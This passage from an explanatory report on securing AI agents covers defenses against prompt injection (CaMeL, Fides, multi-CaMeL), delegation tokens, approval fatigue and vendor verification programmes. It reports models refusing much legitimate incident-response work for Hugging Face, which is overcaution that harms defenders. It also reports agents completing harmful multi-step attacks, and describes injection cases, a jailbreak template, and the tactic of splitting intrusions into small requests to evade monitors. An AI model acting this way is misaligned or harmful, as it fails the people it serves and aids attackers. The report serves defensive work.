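*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, argues that such comparisons make the undefended agent look better than it is, because they leave out the work of approving its actions. In practice, many agents ask for approval before every consequential action. On the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, and Fides needed about 19. The paper also introduces Prudentia, a version of Fides that gives the planner information about labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia finished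 59% of tasks with no human help, compared with 50% for Fides and 24% for the ordinary agent. These figures assume that people approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. Even so, I find the argument persuasive, since a firm that cares about security will have to put work into either approvals or labels.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security, warn that researchers have tested these systems almost entirely against fixed collections of attacks, the same kind of test that once made filters look strong. CaMeL is in a better position than a filter because its guarantee against added steps doesn't depend on how an attacker words the text. A determined attacker would instead target the values, branches, side channels and policies, which nobody has yet tested thoroughly.

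### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that its guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. They asked a team of three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then included the summary, with the planted text in it, in its instruction to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats the coordinator's instructions as its user's request, so it added the attacker's email to its program.

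The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defense, so for that model the test measured only the defenses' drawbacks.

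Strong models lost less performance. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by less than one further point for those two. One of CaMeL's designers, Ilia Shumailov, is a co-author of the study. The researchers ran all the tests without data policies, so their result covers added steps but not altered values, and the fraudster in the invoice example would still have been paid.

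Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program covering everything that might appear on the screen. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading undefended ones. An attacker could also make an agent follow a branch the planner had already written. For example, if the program includes dismissing cookie notices, the agent will click an advertisement that looks like one. Policies don't help much here, because "click at this point" has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

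### Meta's Rule of Two

Many deployers won't rebuild their agents around labels. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, offers a coarser rule for use until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
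- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person's approval.

With A and B, the office agent reads strangers' invoices and the ledger, then drafts a report and a list of payments for the clerk to submit. A planted instruction can no longer make the agent pay the fraudster directly. It can still make the agent leave a final demand out of the report, or add the fraudster's account number to the list, where the clerk may not notice it. Meta also lets such an agent email trusted recipients without review. If two competing suppliers are both trusted recipients, the agent could send one of them the other's prices. The Rule of Two doesn't prevent that, though a confidentiality label would.

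An agent with A and C might answer the firm's public enquiries address without access to the ledger or old mail. Meta expects a hijacking to have no meaningful impact when the agent can't reach anything sensitive, and gives a test environment as an example. On a live address, though, a hijacker could have the agent tell customers, from the firm's real address, that its bank details have changed. A trusted email address could fairly be classed as a sensitive system, which would give this agent all three properties, but then the rule protects only deployers who classify their systems carefully.

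With B and C, the agent reads the ledger and makes payments but accepts invoices only from known suppliers. A criminal who has taken over a known supplier's mailbox gets past this restriction. The agent can also misread an amount or obey a dishonest clerk. Meta says the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or help given to attackers.

Parkinson and colleagues' scheme forbids the same combination as Meta's rule, and splitting the job between sessions has the same weakness under both, because the fraudster's account number can pass from one session to another along with the genuine ones. A strict reading of Meta's rule forbids the session that reads invoices from recording them in the ledger, since that changes state, but then the clerk has to review the entries or type them in.

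### Wrong labels, untrusted requests and one-word answers

A wrong label defeats the scheme. If the clerk pastes a stranger's text into a request, for example, the agent treats it as the clerk's own words. Narisetty and colleagues observe that every system they surveyed comes with too little guidance on assigning labels. They also report that Fides, as deployed, treats data with a forgotten label as trusted. A deployer can reverse that default, so that a forgotten label disrupts some work instead of losing money. Labelling is also easier than spotting attacks, because a firm can decide once that mail from outside is untrusted, whereas a filter has to judge every message, however the attacker rewords it. Pasted text remains a weakness, though a harness could label it separately from what the clerk types.

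Some tasks require doing what an untrusted text asks, such as acting on an email in which a supplier says it has changed banks. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area. If there are only a few possible responses, the planner can write a branch for each in advance. Otherwise, a person can endorse the text. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, which would need ten approvals if the agent simply read it, but only one endorsement. However, endorsing the whole email also endorses any line the reader missed. Endorsing single fields, such as the new account number, is slower but safer. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer an equivalent shortcut for declassification because whether a release is appropriate depends so heavily on the situation.

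Zhou and Zhang point out that limiting the length of an answer does not limit the actions it can trigger. Suppose a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer is too short to contain an instruction, but a false "yes" would still send confidential data out of the firm.

Zhou and Zhang propose checking whether the source has the authority to decide that question. A firm can combine this check with the rule about permitted readers. An email can then prompt the office agent to send the auditor the weekly report, because the auditor is already allowed to read the ledger. The finance manager must approve sending the report to anyone else.

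## Identity, delegation, approval and revocation

A rule that only the finance manager may release the weekly report works only if the mail server can distinguish between the manager, the clerk and an agent. Often it can't identify the agent, because the agent is using the manager's or the clerk's login.

### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

The quickest way to connect the office agent is to give it the clerk's password. The bank's records will then show that the clerk paid an invoice at 14:05, whether the clerk paid it, the agent paid it on the clerk's instructions, or the agent paid it after a stranger's email hijacked it. The agent also inherits every right attached to the account, including ones nobody meant to give it. To cut the agent off, the firm has to change the password, which locks out the clerk too.

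Sharing one account among several agents causes similar trouble. If five agents use the same key and one of them pays a bill twice, the log can't show which one did it, and cancelling the key stops all five.

*AI Identity* (2026) traces these habits to login standards that assume a person is present to give consent and that one application is calling one service. Developers who apply those standards to agents unchanged let the agent replay the user's token or give it a broad, permanent key. Either way, the firm can no longer tell who did what. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for internet standards, calls permanent keys an antipattern because they work for anyone who holds them, don't identify the holder, and are hard to replace.

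An agent needs its own identity, but that alone does not prevent abuse. The update agent that deleted a company's firewall logs for a malicious insider could have done so even with its own account. The system that receives a request needs to identify both the agent and the user it is acting for to determine what the agent may do for that user.

### One payment, from sign-in to the bank

OpenAI's guide and the draft by Kasselman and colleagues describe compatible designs. Suppose the clerk asks the office agent to pay an approved supplier £1,900.

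1. The clerk signs in to the firm's identity provider, the service that verifies its staff. The agent never receives the clerk's password.
2. The firm's systems create a task token. It names the clerk as the user, the office agent as the one acting, and the purpose, which is to pay this week's invoices, up to £2,000 each, until Friday.
3. When the agent is ready to pay, the harness proves the agent's identity and exchanges the task token for a credential that only the bank accepts, that covers only payments, and that expires within minutes.
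4. The bank checks that the credential is genuine, current and meant for the bank. It reads both names and applies its own rules on payees and amounts.
5. Several programs inside the bank handle the payment. They pass along a transaction token tied to this payment and its amount, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it to pay £19,000.

The model never receives any of these credentials, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal them. Such an instruction can still make the model request a payment.

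The fourth step matters most, because the earlier ones only add identifying information to the request. When an agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, the booking system may have correctly identified the caller, but it never checked whether that caller was allowed to cancel the reservation.

Most credentials work for anyone who copies them, but a stricter kind also requires the caller to prove that it holds a secret key stored where the agent runs. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a small system that used such credentials and attacked it. A stolen token failed when they used it from elsewhere, but it worked once the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity. These credentials therefore protect against a token leaking into a log, but much less against someone who has taken over the machine.

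### What OAuth and the Model Context Protocol supply

OAuth is the standard behind screens where you can allow an app to see your calendar. The user approves the request at an authorisation server, which gives the app an access token, so the app never receives the password. The token can already carry the details needed for an agent. In the format that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, separate fields identify the agent, the user, and the service that should accept the token.

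The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way of connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's developer kits. MCP's access rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth. The agent's software must name the server each token is for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other. A malicious calendar server therefore can't take the office agent's token and use it to read the ledger. If a token doesn't cover an operation, the server can list the required permissions, and the agent's software can request them.

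The rules leave a good deal open:

- Authorisation is optional. The rules cover connections over the web, while tools that run on the same computer and exchange text directly with the agent's software take credentials from their surroundings.
- When the software asks for more, it requests the new permissions together with all those it asked for before. This avoids losing access halfway through a job, but it also means that permissions accumulate.
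- The permissions are coarse. The specification's own example is a general permission to write files, which doesn't limit the agent to particular files.
- Nothing requires rights to shrink when one agent hands work to another, and nothing records the chain of agents, as Dantuluri and Sundi point out. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) attributes this to OAuth itself, whose designers did not have such chains in mind.

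A Model Context Protocol extension that is now stable lets an organisation set up access centrally. According to the project's blog, employees get their connected servers at first login without approving each one. If an administrator chooses too broad a permission, it applies to everyone.

### Authenticated delegation and the draft standards

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on it, to record what a user has authorised an agent to do. Their design uses three tokens. The first is the ordinary token that identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how a service can check whether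 the user has withdrawn it. Any service that trusts the identity provider can then verify that the user authorised that agent to do the work.

South and colleagues use a hypothetical medical portal to show why a service might benefit from information about the agents that use it. A physician's agent logs in with the physician's ordinary credentials, so the portal gives it everything, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it writes a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested that a human review the video.

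South and colleagues also suggest that users state permissions in plain language and have a model translate them into exact rules, because plain language is easy to write but too vague to enforce. A user might write that the agent can use the folders for one project but none of the financial ones. The model then lists the folders, and the user corrects and approves the list. The user has to check the rules only once, when their attention is likely to be fresh, but the method relies on them spotting a missing folder. South and colleagues leave testing the translation to later work.

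The standards are still drafts. Kasselman and colleagues, who work for Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, argue that existing protocols can handle most of what is needed. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted their draft and, according to the draft's status page, replaced it with its own version. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) is a parallel draft from Huawei. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes separate payment schemes from Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe. In Google's scheme, the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a transaction.

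The July draft by Kasselman and colleagues excludes two difficult matters from its scope: how to turn a task into a list of permissions, and what format the policy should take. A firm could therefore follow the draft perfectly and still issue the office agent a well-formed, short-lived token that grants access to the entire mailbox.

### Rights that can only shrink

The office agent might give one sub-agent the job of reading invoices and another the job of paying them. Attenuation is the rule that an agent can pass on only rights it holds, or fewer. If K₀ is the clerk's grant and Kᵢ is what the agent at step i of the chain may do, then

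Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

at every step, so everything further down the chain stays inside K₀. If the clerk's grant covers only approved suppliers, no sub-agent can pay a stranger, whatever text reaches its model.

Some tokens use cryptography to ensure that delegated rights can only narrow. Any holder of a macaroon, for example, can add a restriction, but removing one makes the token invalid. Ordinary OAuth token exchange doesn't guarantee this. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that narrowing depends on what the client requests, so a client can request and receive broader rights than an intermediary in the chain held.

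Dantuluri and Sundi compared the two approaches in 2,000 simulated delegations. When agents passed one broad credential down the chain, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. With attenuated tokens, it could perform 1.5 on average. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells agent security, and they chose the size of the environment, so the ratio is weak evidence about a real firm. A more useful result is that with attenuated tokens, the sub-agent's reach depended on its task and would not have grown with the environment. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is no reason to omit the checks. Of the four widely used frameworks they examined, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen confined nothing by default, and MCP provided only partial confinement.

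### One purchase, two agents

Attenuation compares each agent with the one above it. It doesn't compare agents with each other, and Zhou and Zhang show what can go wrong. A user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each of them to buy one. If q is the number each may buy, then

q_A ≤ 1 and q_B ≤ 1, but q_A + q_B = 2

Both agents obey their limits, no one has hijacked anything, and two items arrive.

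A shared count of what remains is the obvious repair, but it fails if checking the count and changing it are separate steps. Agent A looks and sees one item left. Agent B looks a moment later, before A has bought anything, and also sees one. Both buy. An atomic reservation combines the steps, so that nothing can happen between them:

if r ≥ q, set r to r − q; otherwise refuse

Here r is the quantity left and q is the quantity requested. Agent A's reservation reduces r from one to zero, and agent B gets a refusal before it contacts any shop.

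If agent A sends its order and the connection times out, the shop may or may not have received the order. The system must keep the item reserved until the shop confirms what happened, because releasing the reservation would let B buy a second item. If A tries again, it should use the same identifier for both attempts so that a shop that supports this can recognise the duplicate.

Banks and booking systems have used these methods for decades, but Zhou and Zhang point out that agents make them harder to apply. A conventional program retries by sending the same request, whereas an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the order, splitting it in two or using a different tool. If the agent tried a second shop, that shop would have no record of the first order and couldn't recognise a duplicate. The reservation would still work because it counts what the user authorised rather than the orders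 any one shop has received.

*Provable Authority* applies the idea to money. Its protocol issues a single-use credential only after reserving the amount against a per-transaction limit and a total limit. With a shared cap of £5,000 a day, the office agent's third payment of £1,900 would take the total to £5,700, so the system would refuse it. If the firm gave each of two payment agents its own £5,000 cap, they could spend £10,000 between them. Caps of £2,500 each would keep the total within £5,000 without any coordination, but an agent with two £1,900 invoices could then pay only one, even if the other agent had nothing to pay.

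### What revocation can undo

Revoking a grant withdraws permission for future actions. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect on work already under way depends on how far the work has gone.

| What the agent has done | What revocation achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to read the ledger next week | Blocks the read | Copies from earlier reads, which need their own controls |
| Submitted a payment and had no reply | Blocks a second attempt | The first payment may have gone through; only the bank can confirm or cancel it |
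| Emailed the supplier list to a stranger | Nothing for that email | The stranger has the list |

A disclosed document cannot be recalled, so approval and recipient limits must apply before the agent sends the email. After a payment, there may be a short period in which the bank can help. OpenAI advises companies to prepare both to stop the agent and to revoke its credentials, because neither step accomplishes the other.

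Revocation also takes time to spread. Some services check a token themselves without contacting its issuer, and they may keep accepting it until it expires unless they receive a notice. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a shared system for sending these notices and require services that receive one to stop relying on old decisions. Short lifetimes limit the delay, but a fast agent could still do a lot with a five-minute credential. In a June 2026 attack that O'Reilly recounts, an agent got past a failed login in 31 seconds. Even a short-lived credential therefore needs a spending limit.

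When the clerk's grant ends, the sub-agents' tokens should end too. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that keeps a sub-agent working while at least one independent authorisation remains, for example when two people have authorised it. That is sensible when the clerk changes jobs, but if somebody has hijacked the sub-agent, the firm has to revoke every authorisation.

A grant can also become stale without anyone revoking it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, consider a coding agent that a user has authorised to diagnose a failed test. During the session it stores a new rule in its memory, gains a tool with network access, and hands the next stage to a sub-agent that releases software. The user evaluated none of this. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant list the changes it can survive, with any other change suspending it, and that the user set a ceiling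 B on what the agent may ever do under it. If the system proposes permissions P at some later moment, the agent gets

P ∩ B

An agent with a record of good work may gain more of the permissions under the ceiling, but only the user can raise the ceiling. The agent's effects provably stay below the ceiling if the monitor checks every action, correctly judges what each one can do, and is beyond the agent's control. A list that is too strict will constantly suspend the agent, and someone will have to approve it again each time.

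### Approval as a control that fails

Many of the controls described so far rely on a person's approval, and tests of them often assume that this person is very reliable. Shi and colleagues' reviewer never accepted a malicious address, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people stop every malicious action. Real people tire and can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

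Claude Code was originally designed to ask users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic initially found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are for routine, safe commands that an attentive user would also approve.

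Measuring attention requires showing people commands that are known to be dangerous. Hightower (2026) reports that Anthropic did this, and the software company Hyrax gives the details on its blog. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a separate model that screens commands, stopped 937, or 89%. People stopped roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

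On these figures, users would approve a hijacker's command about 86% of the time, and about 95% of the time late in a long session, so their approval is a very weak barrier. Anthropic published the comparison while making the classifier the default on most of its plans, so it had a reason to want this result, and testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files. But even if real users caught three times as many commands, they would still miss more than half. The classifier also missed 116 commands, and attackers can search for wording that gets past it, as they have with other filters.

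Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual requests with little attention. Some users probably reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, but they still have to read the plan to decide that.

Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the agent's own window does not count as authorisation. An attacker who controls the harness could fake the click, or show the finance manager one payment and submit another. They want the authorisation server to ask the user directly, for instance through a notification on the user's phone, and then issue a grant. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this is poorly suited to requests that come up mid-task. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter scheme, SUDP, in which the user approves a standard description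 of the operation, and a separate custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the matching operation.

### Asking less often

The surest way to reduce approval requests is to make more actions safe without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox cut these requests by 84% in the company's own use. The sandbox lets Claude Code write files inside the project and blocks network access by default, so Claude Code doesn't need to ask about each edit (InfoQ, 2026).

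A session that would have produced 100 requests now produces 16. If the figures from the dangerous-command test carry over, the user stays in the early part of the curve and catches perhaps 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%, which is better but still poor. Most of the benefit comes from the sandbox, which prevents some of the harm whether or not anyone is paying attention. The sandbox does need upkeep, since each new capability has to be configured.

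Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for as long as its conditions hold, and grouping related operations into one request. The clerk could approve a list of twelve payments once, and a changed account number would trigger a new request. However, grouping makes a fraudulent payment easier to miss among eleven genuine ones. A system called Janus applies the user's standing rules first and asks the user only about calls those rules don't approve. For the office agent, the firm could allow payments to known suppliers, refuse changes to the approved list, and send the finance manager only new commitments and large amounts. The manager is more likely to read requests properly if they arrive twice a week rather than every minute. OpenAI adds that a request should show the action's effect, the affected resource and the destination, since an approver learns very little from the name of a familiar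 service.

### Audit records and what organisations report

When approval fails, the firm has to reconstruct what happened. Kasselman and colleagues require each record to include the agent, the user it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and any risk information behind it, the time, a number linking related events, and any later revocation with its cause. The records must also reveal tampering. The firm could then trace the bank's entry for the £1,900 payment back to the clerk's task. It should keep the bank's record as well as the agent's, because a hijacked agent may report something false. OpenAI recommends storing as little of the content as possible, since a log full of invoices and emails would be a target for theft.

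Many organisations don't seem to have such records. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported by Zorz (2026) in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 84% claimed to see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work.

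The article names no sponsor alongside these figures, but its commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, which sells software for limiting access between systems. If the 1,100 respondents had been chosen at random, sampling error would be about three percentage points, but surveys of this kind rarely choose at random, and the answers are people's opinions of their own employers. The gap between 84% and 49% is more informative because the same people gave both answers, and it suggests that general claims of visibility are weak evidence.

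O'Reilly collects similar surveys from companies that sell access controls. These too are weak evidence, because the companies profit from the impression that their customers are behind. CyberArk asked 500 US security practitioners in January 2026 and found that 1% had fully adopted access that exists only while someone needs it. In 91% of cases, at least half of the organisation's privileged access was permanent. Delinea found that organisations were about twice as likely to use long-lived credentials (34%) as to grant access at the moment of need (16%). It also found that 74% of organisations considered permanent access for agents and other software necessary to keep their systems running, a less convenient result for a company that sells alternatives.

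## Deciding who may use a capable agent

A criminal who runs an agent on a rented server sets its permissions, holds its credentials and approves its commands, so the controls a careful deployer would use don't restrict the criminal. The vendor still has some power over this user as long as the model runs on the vendor's computers, because every step the agent takes begins with a request to those computers. The vendor can refuse the request, close the account, or decline to open one in the first place.

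### What each layer can observe

Vendors use several barriers together, and each one covers a different part of what the user is doing.

| Layer | What it can observe | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The current conversation, including any cover story | A request that is harmless as worded |
| Filters on requests and outputs | The text going in and coming out | The purpose behind ordinary technical work |
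| Monitoring across an account | Requests over days or weeks | Work spread over several accounts or vendors |
| Ban | The activity that led to it | The same person with a stolen key, and tools already built |
| Identity or professional verification | Documents, employer, past work | What a verified customer does later |
| Release to selected users first | How a small, known group uses the model | How strangers would misuse it |

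The right wording can get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse, as it can in hijacking. According to Guru and colleagues, the filters on Anthropic's most capable models block requests for ransomware or mass data theft outright. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, Anthropic refers users to a verification programme, because the wording of a request can't establish who is asking.

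*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), an early test of whether agents refuse harmful requests, gave them 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The tasks required several steps with simulated tools, and an agent received a high harm score only if it completed those steps competently. Leading models often complied without being tricked. One fixed template of persuasive text raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%.

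Those models are now obsolete, and vendors can train against a fixed set of openly malicious tasks. Real misuse provides more recent evidence. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, Claude carried out or coordinated parts of the attack rather than only answering questions. These cases were selected, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they show that agents on recent models still complete harmful multi-step work for users who disguise it or persist.

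### A harmful project split into innocent requests

The GTG-1002 attackers got past refusals by splitting each intrusion into small technical tasks. A filter that checks one request at a time therefore has little evidence of an attack. Monitoring a whole account works better because it combines weak evidence from many requests.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and the user sends requests of a kind that attackers make 1.5 times as often as other people. If the requests are independent, the odds that this user is an attacker after n of them are

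odds(n) = (1 / 9,999) × 1.5^n

After 10 requests the probability is about 0.6%, which would hardly justify a ban. After 20 it is 25%, and after 30 it is 95%. If the attacker spreads the same 30 requests evenly over five accounts, each account reaches only about 0.1%. The hacktivist who switched among stolen keys gained this advantage, and an attacker who uses several vendors gains it too, unless the vendors share information.

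The calculation also overstates how well monitoring works. A tester hired to check a company's defences also scans for weak points, tries passwords and moves through the network, often in the same order as a criminal. Thirty such requests may show only that the account does offensive security work. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing signals for long autonomous sequences and for models that direct other tools, but professional testers use agents this way too. The vendor needs information from outside the account to distinguish testers from criminals.

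### Verification programmes

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is based on the premise that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, OpenAI, 2026). SecurityBrief describes the program's expansion from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work.

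In August 2026, OpenAI set up two levels of access under Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue offers a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its system-level cyber guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Red offers a specialised model for checking that exploits work and for more advanced research. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) more cautiously says that Blue has safeguards tailored to authorised defensive work.

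Anthropic publishes its entry requirements in more detail. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced a single level of access with three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
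| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, each reviewed together with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anyone can still use Claude to review code or patch known flaws without joining. Individuals who apply must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, staff who attack its systems to test them, must provide certificates, public work or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

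The programme applies least privilege to the access it grants. Anthropic advises organisations to reserve the top tier for the few people whose work the middle tier still blocks, and to leave staff who do no security work out of the programme.

A vendor uses these checks to learn who a customer is and what it has done before. An employee of an approved testing firm could still attack a company that never agreed to a test, so Anthropic also keeps data on what members do and monitors it for misuse.

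### Releasing a model to selected users first

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the model's successor was available in the company's Claude Security product by August. In October, the verification programme added Mythos 5.1. By then, about six months after Glasswing launched, access had widened to individuals on paid plans who pass the Defense check.

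OpenAI has also staged its releases. In August, it delayed a model called Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, Axios reports. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November the company offered GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers. OpenAI trained this model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

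An early group of defenders can show a vendor which legitimate work its filters block. It reveals much less about misuse, because the vendor has tried to keep likely abusers out. Another reason for Glasswing, according to Guru and colleagues, is that Anthropic can study a model's offensive abilities before attackers have access to it.

Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in an essay of 30 November 2026. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

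An admission that costs a company sales is better evidence than its usual assurances. Outsiders would still need to see the standard and the test results to judge how far the filters fell short and whether Anthropic resumes too early.

A pause by one vendor doesn't stop users from going to another. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices spread because they attract recruits and sometimes customers, which leads competitors to copy them. That may work among companies that compete for the same people, but it is less likely to influence a developer that attracts some users because it refuses nothing.

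### What the September figures can show

The misuse cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one involved Fable or Mythos, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's output to train another model.

The stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos may deserve some of the credit, but the result doesn't prove it. Few people had access to Mythos, and Glasswing began four months into the nine months that the report covers. With so little use, a vendor might find no misuse even if its filters did nothing. If Fable and Mythos had made up 5% of all use, and misuse were spread evenly, the chance that 20 cases would include none from those classes is

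0.95^20 ≈ 36%

If these models had made up 20% of use, the chance of seeing no cases would have fallen to about 1%. The absence of cases is therefore informative only if many people were using them.

Attackers may also not have needed the top models, because a cheaper model is good enough for the familiar methods that most of them used. Some misuse of the top models may have gone undetected. If the filters did turn attackers away, those attackers may have done the same harm with another company's model, so the filters would have worked for Anthropic without protecting the victims.

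To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often people attempted misuse on each class of model and how often the safeguards stopped them. Anthropic decided in November that its classifiers were not good enough for more capable models, which is another reason to interpret the September result cautiously.

### A key stolen from a verified customer

Verification makes some accounts more valuable to thieves. A key stolen from an approved red team would give the thief a model that helps write exploits, whereas an ordinary key would come with the usual filters. The thief's requests for exploits would also look normal on the red team's account. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen AI key for about three weeks, although Anthropic doesn't say that the key's owner was a verified customer.

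Anthropic's programme limits how long such a key works. Keys in the Defense tier expire within seven days, and the tier will stop allowing them on 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends replacing them with workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity to get a short-lived credential. The setup instructions for the two upper tiers already require customers to switch keys off, although the application requires only that they replace them every seven days.

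A seven-day limit would have cut the thieves' access from three weeks to at most one, unless they could also copy the replacement key. Even a few days is a long time for attackers who can take over a company's cloud systems in hours. Red Team applicants must also attest that they use company-controlled devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. These precautions make theft harder if applicants actually take them.

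### An incident responder whom the filters blocked

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion in July 2026 that OpenAI (2026) later linked to one of OpenAI's own model evaluations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried commercial models, which blocked the work. Its staff needed to submit large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code from a log of more than 17,000 events, and the providers' guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

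The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and in hours finished an analysis that would usually take days. Its disclosure doesn't name the models that refused, but Fortune (2026) says that Hugging Face later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Axios reported in August that many defenders were also experiencing high refusal rates across frontier models.

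Anthropic's Defense tier now covers this kind of work, but its two-day approval target is too slow for an intrusion that spreads over a weekend, so responders have to apply before an incident. Anthropic warns that even approved members may have some permitted work refused. Before October, the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so membership would not have helped Hugging Face with Fable.

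Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves, partly to avoid being locked out and to keep attack data and stolen credentials from leaving their systems.

### Open-weight models and the value of a delay

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because no vendor controlled the company's access to the model. Attackers benefit for the same reason. Someone who downloads a model's weights can remove filters, retrain the model to stop refusing, and keep using it after a ban. Critics of access controls conclude that the controls burden defenders while determined attackers use something else. The surveillance platform in Mali, which runs on local models, supports their case.

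How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of about three months between the best open-weight model and the best public closed models on general benchmarks. His comparison leaves out models that vendors have not released to the public, which may have a longer lead.

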